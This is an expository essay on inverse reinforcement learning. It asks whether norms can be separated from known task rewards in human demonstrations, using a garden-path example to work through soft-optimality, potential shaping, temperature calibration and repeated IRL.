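# Separating Norms from Task Goals in Behaviour Learned from Demonstrations

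## What is mixed together in a demonstration?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a machine learns how to act from records of people, or other experts, doing a task. Each record, called a demonstration, is the sequence of situations the person met and the action they took in each. People seldom pursue only a goal. A shopper who goes in for milk also queues and pays, and may walk down the same aisle every week for no reason. Getting the milk is the goal, queueing and paying are norms, and the aisle is a habit, but the record contains only the shopper's actions and does not distinguish the three. Researchers often know the goal already, because they set the task, and want to know whether they can infer the norms from the rest of the behaviour.

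A small example shows most of the difficulty. People walking from a garden gate to the door of a house can cut the lawn or take the path round it. As a way of reaching the door, crossing the lawn is worth 10 and taking the path is worth 8, yet people take the path 88% of the time. They also tap the gatepost on the way in 95% of the time, although this has no effect on the task. Suppose they keep off the grass because people there expect it of one another, and tap the post out of habit. An observer with only the recordings sees two regularities, and the habit is the more regular one.

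### From rewards to behaviour and back

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it as a minimal set of variables that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes how the system will evolve, however it got there. An *action* is what the agent does in a state. A *reward*, r(s, a), is a number that scores taking action a in state s, and a *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

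r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the garden it is simplest to treat the route as a single action at the gate, worth 10 or 8 to the task, and the tap as another, worth nothing.

A reward function is easy to write down for some tasks and hard for others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an easy case (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as hard ones. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as posed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes IRL a little more loosely, as inferring a reward function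 that explains an expert's demonstrations. Usually many reward functions would explain the same demonstrations.

Strictly optimal behaviour is a poor fit for the garden. A perfect maximiser with a clear favourite would take the same route every time, and 88% is not every time. Most current work therefore assumes a *soft-optimal demonstrator*, who chooses better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

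Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the value the person can expect afterwards, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and τ, the *temperature*, measures how noisy the person's choices are. When τ is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, the choice is close to random. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula from different assumptions. In the economists' version, people choose the best action every time, but for reasons that vary from one occasion to the next and that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, the person has a direct preference for some randomness. Under the same formula, then, the 12% who cross the lawn may have had a good reason that day, or their choice may have been random.

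### Adding a norm to a task

The model that makes separation look feasible is a sum:

r(s, a) = r_task(s, a) + r_norm(s, a)

The task reward, r_task, scores progress towards the stated goal. The *normative reward*, r_norm, reflects the norms the demonstrator follows. In the garden example, it would be a penalty for stepping on the grass.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) sets up a closely related model. A human does separate tasks over a working day (getting coffee, driving to work, dealing with co-workers), and the agent knows the reward for each. The human also has a second reward, which the agent does not know and which is the same for every task. The paper's other example is parallel parking. It is easy to reward a car for ending up in the space, but a car can do that and still box in its neighbours. Courtesy to other drivers is part of the second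 reward, and applies equally on the motorway.

Using a sum assumes, among other things, that every norm can be traded off against the task. If the short cut is valuable enough, the model's walker will cross the lawn. That trade-off seems right for lawns but wrong for killing someone who is in the way. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little object instead that an agent with only a reward function cannot cite a norm when asked to justify itself, and cannot represent two norms as being in conflict. They therefore want agents to hold explicit statements of what is obligatory and what is permitted.

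Some norms, such as "return what you borrowed", depend on more than the current state. Adding the history to the state can fix this, but a state description can be good enough to predict where a robot will be in two seconds without including who lent it a ladder. The choice of state variables therefore limits which norms the learner can find.

### What counts as a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses "norm" broadly, for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's narrower account of *social* norms is more useful here because it is based on preferences. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, so someone who adores chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla.

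A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of the people who matter to them follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to follow it. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. If only the first matters, the pattern is a descriptive norm, such as a fashion for very high heels, which people can ignore without being told off. If neither matters, the pattern is a custom, such as putting up umbrellas in the rain, which people do whatever their neighbours are doing.

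This notion of preference suits IRL, since an inferred reward is also a summary of choices. A normative reward therefore need not reflect anyone's approval. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, describes how a norm of veiling could persist even though most of the women who follow it dislike it, because each takes the others' compliance as a sign of conviction. A learner watching these women would infer a strong reward for wearing the veil, and that reward would correctly predict what they do next.

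The conditions are harder to fit into the additive model, which assumes that a person's r_norm stays the same from task to task. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense changes with beliefs about other people. If the walkers came to think that nobody minded about the grass, they would start to cross it, and the penalty would vanish even though the lawn and the errand had not changed. Other people's expectations could in principle be included in the state, but recordings of people crossing gardens seldom contain them. Moral rules are easier to handle because, on Bicchieri's account, a person's commitment to one does not depend on what others do or think. The same rule can be a social norm for one walker and a moral rule for another, and r_norm has to cover both.

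Norms that forbid things are also hard to identify because the evidence for them is that people rarely do something, such as walk on the grass. Bicchieri argues that nobody can tell whether a prohibition explains this without looking into people's beliefs and expectations. She cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no one could offer help and leave them with a favour to repay. The norm of reciprocity explains their behaviour, but a camera would have recorded people mending roofs at night and no exchange of favours.

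### What counts as a habit

In everyday speech a habit is anything a person does regularly, and Bicchieri sometimes uses the word that way too. Psychologists use it more narrowly, for a link between a situation and a response that repetition has built up and the situation then triggers. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, give two standard signs of a habit: the behaviour continues when its outcome loses value, and when it no longer produces that outcome. A goal-directed action changes in both cases. Automaticity does not distinguish habits from norm-following, because people also follow norms without thinking.

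In the best-known demonstration outside the laboratory, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers. The popcorn was either an hour old or a week old. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale, by about 30 percentage points of the box. People with a strong cinema-popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box either way, although they liked the stale popcorn no better than anyone else did. When the setting was a meeting room with music videos, strong-habit eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn, by about 23 points. In a second experiment, they ate less of it even in the cinema when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

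In the cinema, the strong-habit group did eat somewhat less of the stale popcorn, by about 10 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, argue that failing to find sensitivity to outcomes does not prove a habit, since people who are confused or forgetful look the same. Neal and colleagues have stronger evidence than a null result alone, because they found the interaction they had predicted between freshness, place and strength of habit, though it was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043).

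More recent work gives reason for caution about how readily habits form. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) repeated a key-pressing task with money in place of food, so that the devalued outcome cost participants something. Most participants adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who didn't tended to be people for whom the devaluation had not worked, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. Habits in the strict sense surely exist, but people may often persist in behaviour that looks habitual because they still want the outcome.

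### The residual is not the norm

The *residual reward* is what must be added to the known task reward to explain the demonstrated behaviour. In the garden, it must favour the path, because the task reward alone favours the lawn by two points. It must also favour tapping the post, because this action occurs 95% of the time despite being worth nothing to the task. Only the preference for the path belongs in the normative reward.

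If the tap really is a habit, it does not belong in a reward function, because the gate triggers it and the walker has no goal in tapping. But IRL assumes that behaviour pursues reward, so a learner with no other way to represent a regularity will represent it as reward. This can change the behaviour. A person with the habit taps once in passing, but an agent that earns reward for each tap may have reason to make a detour to the gate, or to stand there tapping.

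Besides norms and habits, the residual can include preferences, false beliefs and the observer's own errors. Some walkers may like the roses beside the path, and others may wrongly believe that the lawn is a bog. If the observer has misjudged the task, and the path is really worth 11, that error also goes into the residual and looks like respect for the grass. The second reward of Amin and colleagues is a residual in this sense. They mean it to cover the human's health and finances along with moral and legal principles. Their second reward stays constant across tasks, but this doesn't help much to separate norms from habits, since the walkers tap the gatepost on every errand that starts at the gate.

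### Why not copy everything?

An agent could imitate the human without separating norms from task goals. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats the recordings as pairs of states and actions and learns to predict the action from the state, without modelling why the human chose it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is enough if the task and the surroundings never change, because after one full demonstration the agent can mimic the human from then on. A robot that only ever walks from that gate to that door can go round the lawn and tap the post without offending anyone.

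If the robot must now go from the gate to a shed on the far side of the lawn, the copied policy doesn't help, because it only covers walking to the door. The usual argument for learning rewards instead of policies is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Ng and Russell put it in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences this way from 110 million trips and improved its measure of global route quality by 16–24%. Route-finding can use the total reward unchanged, because each new trip is the same kind of task.

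The total reward also fails for the shed, which is a different task, because it still contains the 10 and the 8 for reaching the door. The robot needs the new task reward plus whatever carries over from the old behaviour. It keeps off the grass if only the normative part carries over, but it also taps the post if the whole residual does.

It is easy to get this wrong with a simple rule for extracting norms. Scheutz and Little's learner treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one it has seen in that state, and treats the alternatives as permitted once it has seen more than one. They acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only have been the best one for the task. After observing one typical walker in the garden, the learner treats both keeping to the path and tapping the post as obligatory. Then someone crosses the lawn. The rule assumes that everyone observed is following the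 norms, so crossing is now permitted, and an agent choosing the best permitted route to the door will cross the lawn. If the person who crossed also tapped the post, as nearly all walkers do, tapping is still obligatory.

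## If the task reward is known, can the rest be found by subtraction?

The obvious way to find the residual is to fit a total reward to the recordings with IRL and then subtract the task reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a version called inverse reward correction in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner looks for a term that makes the expert's behaviour optimal when added to the known reward.

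Subtraction doesn't give a unique answer, because many residuals fit the behaviour exactly, even with unlimited recordings from one environment. Knowing the task reward doesn't reduce their number. Some of the differences between these residuals are harmless as long as the robot stays in the same garden, but a wrong guess about how noisy people's behaviour is makes the norm look stronger or weaker than it is.

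Suppose for now that nobody taps the gatepost, so that whatever is left after subtraction is the norm. Suppose also that the recordings never run out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the observer can then get the policy by counting, because the share of visits to a state on which the person takes a given action converges to the probability of that action. Counting also gives the probability of each next state. The observer must still work out which rewards could have produced that policy.

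### A perfect demonstrator gives only a bound

Suppose walkers always choose the best route and always go round by the path. If n is the amount by which the norm favours the path, then the path's total, 8 + n, must be at least the lawn's 10, so n is at least 2. The recordings would be the same whether the norm was worth 2.1 or 200, or was an absolute ban.

If the walkers always crossed the lawn instead, n would be at most 2. There might be no norm, or a mild one that people override because the short cut is worth more. If people always choose their best action, a norm too weak to change that choice has no effect on their behaviour.

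The norm is even harder to identify without a known task reward. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Knowing the task reward doesn't quite rule this out, because a norm worth exactly 2 cancels the advantage of the lawn and leaves the walker indifferent.

### Noise turns the bound into a number

The walkers in the original example take the path only 88% of the time. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by the temperature:

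log(0.88/0.12) = ((8 + n) − 10)/τ

The left side is about 2, so n = 2τ + 2. With a temperature of 1, the norm is worth 4.

Noisy people reveal more than perfect ones because how often they lapse depends on how much reward they lose by it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make the same observation about people who compare two pieces of behaviour, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Noiseless comparisons show only which piece is better, while comparisons with this kind of noise also show by how much. They add that many other kinds of noise don't have this property. The figure of 4 therefore depends on the exponential choice rule as well as on the recordings.

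### The formula for the residual

Treating the route as a single choice hides another unknown, which appears once actions have consequences further on. Let V(s) be the value that a soft-optimal person can expect from state s onwards:

V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

This is the denominator of the choice rule in another form, so the rule becomes π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). Taking logs gives

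τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γE[V(s')], where E averages over the states s' that the action may lead to. Replacing r with r_task + r_norm and rearranging gives the residual:

r_norm(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) − r_task(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer has the policy, the task reward and the transition probabilities. Even if the observer also knows τ and γ, the subtraction requires V. V is the value of the *total* reward, so it depends on the norm that the observer is trying to find and can't be computed from the task reward alone.

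The policy doesn't determine V either. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has those values. They explain this by counting unknowns. With 100 states and 5 actions in each, there are 500 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state.

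Subtracting the task reward still leaves 100 unknowns. Behaviour depends only on the total reward, and each total that fits the behaviour leaves a different residual when r_task is subtracted. Because r_task is the same for every candidate, subtracting it shifts the set of candidates without shrinking it.

The candidates can be very different, as the garden example shows. We can treat the walk as two steps. At the gate, people step onto the lawn or the path, and then they walk to the door and collect the 10 or the 8. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the following three residuals explain the 88% equally well.

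| Action | Penalty for stepping onto the grass | Penalty for being on the grass | V set to zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: step onto the lawn | −4 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Gate: step onto the path | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lawn: walk to the door | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Path: walk to the door | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Whole route by the lawn | −4 | −4 | −12.1 |
| Whole route by the path | 0 | 0 | −8.1 |

Under all three, the path scores 4 more over the whole route. Setting V to zero produces a "norm" that heavily penalises reaching the door. That penalty is absurd as a norm, but the total reward still predicts the right behaviour. A learner could easily arrive at a similar norm. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods in effect treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

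### Potential shaping

*Potential shaping* turns any one of these residuals into any other. It adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state and is called the potential. In the table, giving the lawn a potential of −4 and every other state a potential of zero moves the penalty from stepping onto the grass to being on it. The additions cancel from one step to the next, so their total over a whole route depends only on where the person started.

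Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how designers can use shaping, which adds extra rewards as hints for a learning agent, without changing what the agent should finally do. They proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Conversely, they proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make the agent settle on a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

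*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that shaping raises Q by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action available in a state. The soft-optimal choice rule compares actions within a state, so the equal increases cancel and the action probabilities do not change.

The converse matters more here because it limits the ambiguity. The economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) reached it first, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, where they worked out exactly what choices leave undetermined about preferences in the economists' version of the model. In Kang's restatement, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues proved the equivalent result in the language of reinforcement learning, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended it to continuous states and actions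 in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards in situations that nobody reaches are also undetermined.

A perfect demonstrator's behaviour in a single environment is consistent with many more reward functions than those that differ only by potential shaping. For example, raising the norm's penalty for crossing the lawn from 3 to 200 is not potential shaping, yet it doesn't change what a perfect walker does. It would make a soft-optimal walker almost stop crossing the lawn.

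### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether the ambiguity in the residual matters depends on what the learner will use the residual for. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by grouping reward functions in two ways, by the data they would produce and by how well they would serve the intended purpose. The ambiguity is harmless if rewards that would produce the same data always serve that purpose equally well.

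By this test, soft-optimal demonstrations are enough to find the best policy in the environment where people gave them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that they even determine the ranking of all policies there. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that using the log of the observed policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, in units where the temperature is 1. This holds only if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

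These results make subtraction more useful than the formula suggests. It works for a new task in an unchanged environment, provided that the observer has the right temperature. For example, the robot going to the shed needs the reward for the shed plus the residual. Any two candidate residuals differ only by shaping, which doesn't change behaviour, whatever reward it is added to. All three residuals in the table would therefore send the robot the same way, including the one that punishes people for reaching the door.

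However, "unchanged" is a strict condition. If errands now end at the shed instead of the door, the transitions are slightly different, and a stray potential on the shed becomes a reward or penalty for arriving there.

Larger changes cause more trouble. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the state that an action leads to, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose the owner of the house is at the window half the time. The norm might impose a penalty of 4 for every crossing, or 8 when the owner is looking and nothing otherwise. The average penalty is the same, so people behave the same way, provided they can't check the window first. If a hedge then grows in front of the window, people still keep off the grass under the flat penalty but start to cross under the other. An observer couldn't tell from the recordings which to expect.

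Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the transitions in the new environment differ at all from those in the old one, then for any true reward, some rewards that fit the data are as wrong in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions make a difference in the environment. These worst-case results show that a good fit guarantees nothing after such a change, but not that a learned reward will usually fail.

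The result about transitions assumes that rewards can depend on the next state, but potential shaping can cause problems even when they can't. For example, if the path ices over and people sometimes slip onto the lawn, a penalty for *stepping* onto the grass no longer has the same effect as a penalty for *being* on it.

### Actions on which the norm is silent

To get a single residual, the observer has to assume something about it. Economists usually assume an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Kang's example is a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, in which the analyst treats the cost of a new engine as known.

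For norms, the natural anchor is an action on which the norm is silent. If a₀ is such an action in state s, its total reward is just its task reward, and the formula for the residual becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = r_task(s, a₀) − τ log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s')]

With one such equation for each state, V has exactly one solution, and the residual for every other action follows. The known task reward helps here because it supplies the anchor's value. van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the reward's average over the actions in each state, such as zero, also fixes the reward, even if its value for any single action is unknown.

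Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any pattern of preferences between actions. That is fair if the aim is to predict choices in the same environment. But the claim that a norm does not apply to an action is factual and can be false. In the table, assuming that the norm does not apply to the walk from the lawn to the door selects the penalty for stepping onto the grass. Someone who thinks the norm prohibits being on the grass would reject that anchor.

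Another way to choose a residual is to apply a general preference for simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity, which favours rewards with few non-zero entries. Sparsity would rule out the penalty for reaching the door, but it can't distinguish between the other two residuals, because each has one non-zero entry.

### The temperature problem

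The residuals so far are based on an assumed temperature of 1. In the lawn example, where n = 2τ + 2, the norm is worth 3 if the temperature is 0.5, 4 if it is 1 and 8 if it is 3, and all three combinations fit the recordings perfectly. An observer who thinks people are careless will infer a stronger norm than one who thinks they choose carefully, since it would take a lot to keep careless people on the path 88% of the time.

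Work on IRL often sets the temperature by convention or assumes it is known. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, so behaviour doesn't identify the temperature separately from the scale of the reward. van der Laan and colleagues set it to 1 for this reason. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which deals with competing players, objects that this assumption is often unrealistic. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the recovered reward is on the wrong scale.

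A wrong scale hardly matters for the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard soft-optimal models still rank policies correctly if the temperature is wrong, because the error multiplies all the rewards by the same factor.

Subtraction removes this protection. If the observer's total reward is, say, three times too large, subtracting a task reward of the right size does not leave a fixed multiple of the true norm. In the garden, the total advantage of the path is 2τ, which is 1, 2 or 6 for the three temperatures, so the total reward favours the path at every temperature. Subtracting the task reward, which favours the lawn by 2, leaves a norm worth 3, 4 or 8. If the lawn saves 5 instead of 2 on the robot's next errand, a robot that has inferred a norm worth 3 or 4 will cross, and one that has inferred 8 will go round. Once the task reward has its own units, setting the temperature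 to 1 is an empirical claim about people.

The temperature can even determine whether there seems to be a norm. Suppose a second garden has the same task values, but 60% of people cross the lawn. The log-odds now favour the lawn by about 0.4, so n = 2 − 0.4τ. If the temperature is 1, people there have a norm worth 1.6, which many of them override. If it is 5, there is no norm, and noise alone explains why 40% take the path. If it is 10, the residual is −2, as if people liked walking on grass.

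This can't happen in the original garden, where n is above 2 at every temperature. When most people act against the task reward, the temperature affects the size of the residual but not its sign. When most people follow the task reward, but less consistently than one might expect, the sign also depends on the temperature.

### Using the task reward as a ruler

The way out is to find choices on which the norm is silent and the task reward is not. Suppose that at another gate the same people choose between two gravel paths, worth 8 and 7 to the task, and that neither goes near the grass. Only the task reward separates the two paths, so the temperature is the difference in task reward divided by the log-odds:

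τ = (8 − 7) / log(share taking the better path / share taking the worse one)

If 73% take the better path, the log-odds and the temperature are both about 1, which makes the norm about the lawn worth 4. If only 58% do, the temperature is about 3 and the norm is worth about 8. Because the task reward is known, we can measure how often people pass up one unit of value when nothing else is at stake, and use that rate to convert the 88% into a value for the norm.

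The method extends to longer tasks. One silent action in each state fixes V for any given temperature, and one more somewhere in the environment usually fixes the temperature too. The extra action has to differ in value from the alternative, because people split evenly between two equally good paths whatever their temperature. The norm also must not apply to anything that follows the action. If the path later runs beside a neighbour's windows, for example, the choice to take it no longer depends on the task reward alone.

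The calibration also assumes that people are equally noisy in both places, which is hard to check. If the noise comes from reasons the observer can't see, as in the economists' version of the model, then reasons to cut across a lawn, such as rain or a lost ball, may vary more than reasons to prefer one gravel path to another. People also differ in how noisy they are. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) allows for this by modelling each recorded trajectory as generated by one reward and one temperature, so that careful and careless demonstrators can share a reward. A habit of taking one gravel path or a mistake in the task values would also distort the measurement.

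Any error in the temperature causes an error in the norm's estimated value, which is larger the more faithfully people follow the norm. At 88% compliance the norm is worth 2 + 2τ, so an error of 0.5 in the temperature shifts the estimate by 1. If 99% of people kept to the path, the norm would be worth 2 + 4.6τ, and the same error would shift the estimate by 2.3. As compliance approaches 100%, the estimate becomes useless, and the observer can conclude only that the norm is worth at least 2, as with the perfect walkers.

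## What extra observations would pin down the residual reward?

An observer can measure the penalty for the grass by watching different errands under the same norm. Recordings from different gardens can often show whether the penalty is for stepping onto the grass or for being on it. More recordings of the same errand in the same garden would settle neither question.

### Changing the errand

Suppose a walker always chooses the best route, and crossing the lawn carries a penalty of 3.3. The observer knows only that the penalty is between 0 and 8, but can set errands that vary how much reward the walker loses by keeping to the path. The walker takes the path whenever that loss is smaller than the penalty.

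| Cost of the detour | What the walker does | The penalty lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | crosses the lawn | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | takes the path | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | takes the path | 3 and 4 |
| 3.5 | crosses the lawn | 3 and 3.5 |

Each detour reduces the task reward by the midpoint of the remaining range, so each errand halves that range. Ten errands would narrow it to less than 0.01. Several errands therefore turn the perfect walker's bound into a numerical estimate in units of task reward, without requiring a temperature.

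Amin and colleagues prove that the same method works for a whole reward function at once. In their model, called repeated IRL, the person acts optimally for θ + R, where θ is the residual reward, which stays constant across tasks, and R is the current task's reward. The value of θ lies between −1 and 1 in every state and is 0 in one reference state. The agent sets up an artificial environment in which every other state offers two actions: stay there forever, or move permanently to the reference state. If the person stays in state s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if the person leaves, it is at most 0. The agent then changes R(s) to test the midpoint of the remaining range for θ(s).

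Each demonstration here shows what the person would do from every starting state, so it tests all the states at once, and the number of tasks needed doesn't grow with the number of states. Finding θ to within ε takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks, and seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. However, with a thousand states, a real person would have to make a thousand choices per task.

Even with unlimited tasks, the learner can determine θ only up to a constant added in every state, which never affects behaviour. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), let the learner change the environment but gave it no task rewards to vary. The learner could then recover the reward only up to a shift and a change of scale, whereas a known task reward fixes the scale.

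### Walkers who make mistakes

A single noisy choice can mislead a binary search. If the walker crosses the lawn once when the detour lowers the reward by 3, the observer concludes that the penalty is between 2 and 3 and uses every later errand to search the wrong range. With a temperature of 1, the walker would make that crossing 43% of the time.

The remedy is to watch many walks at each cost. For soft-optimal walkers, if n is again the amount by which the norm favours the path,

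log(share taking the path / share crossing) = (n − cost of the detour)/τ

In the original garden, where the detour reduced the reward by 2, norms worth 3, 4 and 8 fitted equally well at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 3, respectively. If the detour reduces the reward by 5 instead, these three pairs predict that 2%, 27% and 73% of people will take the path. Observing a second errand with a different detour penalty therefore identifies both the norm's value and the temperature. Unlike the comparison of gravel paths, it doesn't require a choice that the norm doesn't affect.

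This method requires the norm and the temperature to stay the same across errands. A third errand can test this, because its share must lie on the curve that the first two determine. It might not if people think that fetching medicine excuses a short cut and fetching a newspaper does not, even when the detour is equally inconvenient. The experiment may also change the norm. Walkers who are paid more to cross the lawn may conclude that the owner doesn't mind, which would weaken a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. I expect small, ordinary variations between errands to be safer than large payments.

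Passing the test wouldn't show that the residual is a norm, since a habit can also follow people from errand to errand.

### When nobody chooses the tasks

Most observers cannot choose which tasks they see. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the agent propose a policy for each new task. If the policy is worse than the person's own by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

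The agent keeps a set of candidate values for θ, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts as if the centre c were the truth. Let x be the vector that gives the share of time, with later time discounted, that the agent's policy spends in each state, and let x* be the same for the person's policy. The value of a policy is then the product of its vector with the total reward. After a mistake, two things hold:

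(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the person's policy is better by more than ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the agent's policy looked at least as good from c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The task reward cancels, and the inequality places θ on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half.

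If θ has d unknown components, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). No cut removes a candidate whose components are all within ε/2 of the truth, so the volume has a lower bound and the mistakes must eventually stop. Amin and colleagues bound their number by 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε), which is of order d² log(d/ε). With ten unknown components and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,060 mistakes, whereas binary search would find all ten values to within 0.1 in four tasks.

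Some of this difference is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues imagine an adversary who asks about one component at a time and always sets the task reward so that the right answer depends on whether that component is above or below the midpoint of the range the agent still considers possible. The agent can only guess, and is wrong about half the time. Each answer halves the range for just one of the d components, so any algorithm makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Binary search avoids the factor of d only because each demonstration halves the range for every component at once.

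If the residual reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being on the grass or boxing in another car, d is the number of features rather than the number of states. This makes the guarantee far more useful for norms, but only if someone has listed the right features.

Amin and colleagues also adapt the algorithm to people who demonstrate single trajectories instead of whole policies. The person takes over at the point where the agent went wrong, because a fresh start might never reach the same situation. The agent then averages over batches of mistakes before each cut, and the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). This is probably the most natural arrangement for real demonstrators, but it still relies on the person to notice what went wrong. Amin and colleagues suggest that a lapse the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. This is less convincing for norms that protect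 someone else, since a driver who has just parked may not notice that a neighbour can't get out.

### Why few mistakes don't mean that the agent knows the norm

Suppose that every detour lowers the task reward by either 1 or 6. An agent that initially guesses a penalty of 4, the middle of its range, takes the path when the loss is 1 and crosses the lawn when it is 6, as does the walker, whose penalty is 3.3. The agent makes no mistakes and therefore sees no demonstrations, so after a thousand errands its candidate penalties still range from 0 to 8. The algorithm ignores the person's approval, but even using it would only place the penalty roughly between 1 and 6. If a detour then lowers the reward by 3.6, the agent takes it, whereas the walker would have crossed the lawn.

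Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the agent err again, the agent would know θ to within ε. But the agent can't confirm this condition from a clean record on the tasks it has met, because the condition covers every task that might arise. For example, a robot that has served an office for years without complaint may have learned nothing about how its users would want it to behave in a fire.

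### Choosing tasks in a fixed environment

An observer who can't rebuild the garden may still be able to choose the errands. Amin and colleagues have the agent set the task reward to R = −c, where c is its current estimate of the residual, so that the two cancel. If the estimate were right, every route would be equally good, so any clear preference the person shows must come from an error in the estimate. In the garden, this means making the detour reduce the task reward by the current best guess of the penalty, as the binary search did.

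This works only as far as people's options differ. Suppose that daisies grow right across the lawn, so that nobody can cross without treading on them. A norm against walking on grass and a norm against crushing daisies then predict the same behaviour on every errand, whatever it pays. Amin and colleagues measure the problem with a diversity score, spread(X), where X collects the vectors x for K available policies. The score is the smallest singular value of X after subtracting the average policy, which measures how much the policies differ in the direction where they differ least. After a number of well-chosen tasks of order d² log(d/ε), the error in each component of θ can be as small as

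ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

With the daisies, the score is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. K can be very large, but the result also holds for a small set of very different policies.

Amin and colleagues attach the residual reward to states, so it can penalise being on the grass but not stepping onto it. If the residual can also depend on actions, potential shaping makes it ambiguous again, and no choice of tasks in a fixed environment removes that ambiguity.

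### Changing the environment

Suppose the path ices over, and a quarter of the people who take it slip onto the lawn and continue to the door from there. If the norm penalises stepping onto the grass, a slip incurs no penalty and shortens the walk, so at a temperature of 1 the share taking the path rises from 88% to 92%. If the norm penalises being on the grass, the share falls to 82%. Under the odd residual that penalised reaching the door, the share stays at 88%. Observing people for one icy week could therefore distinguish these three explanations, which dry weeks alone would not do.

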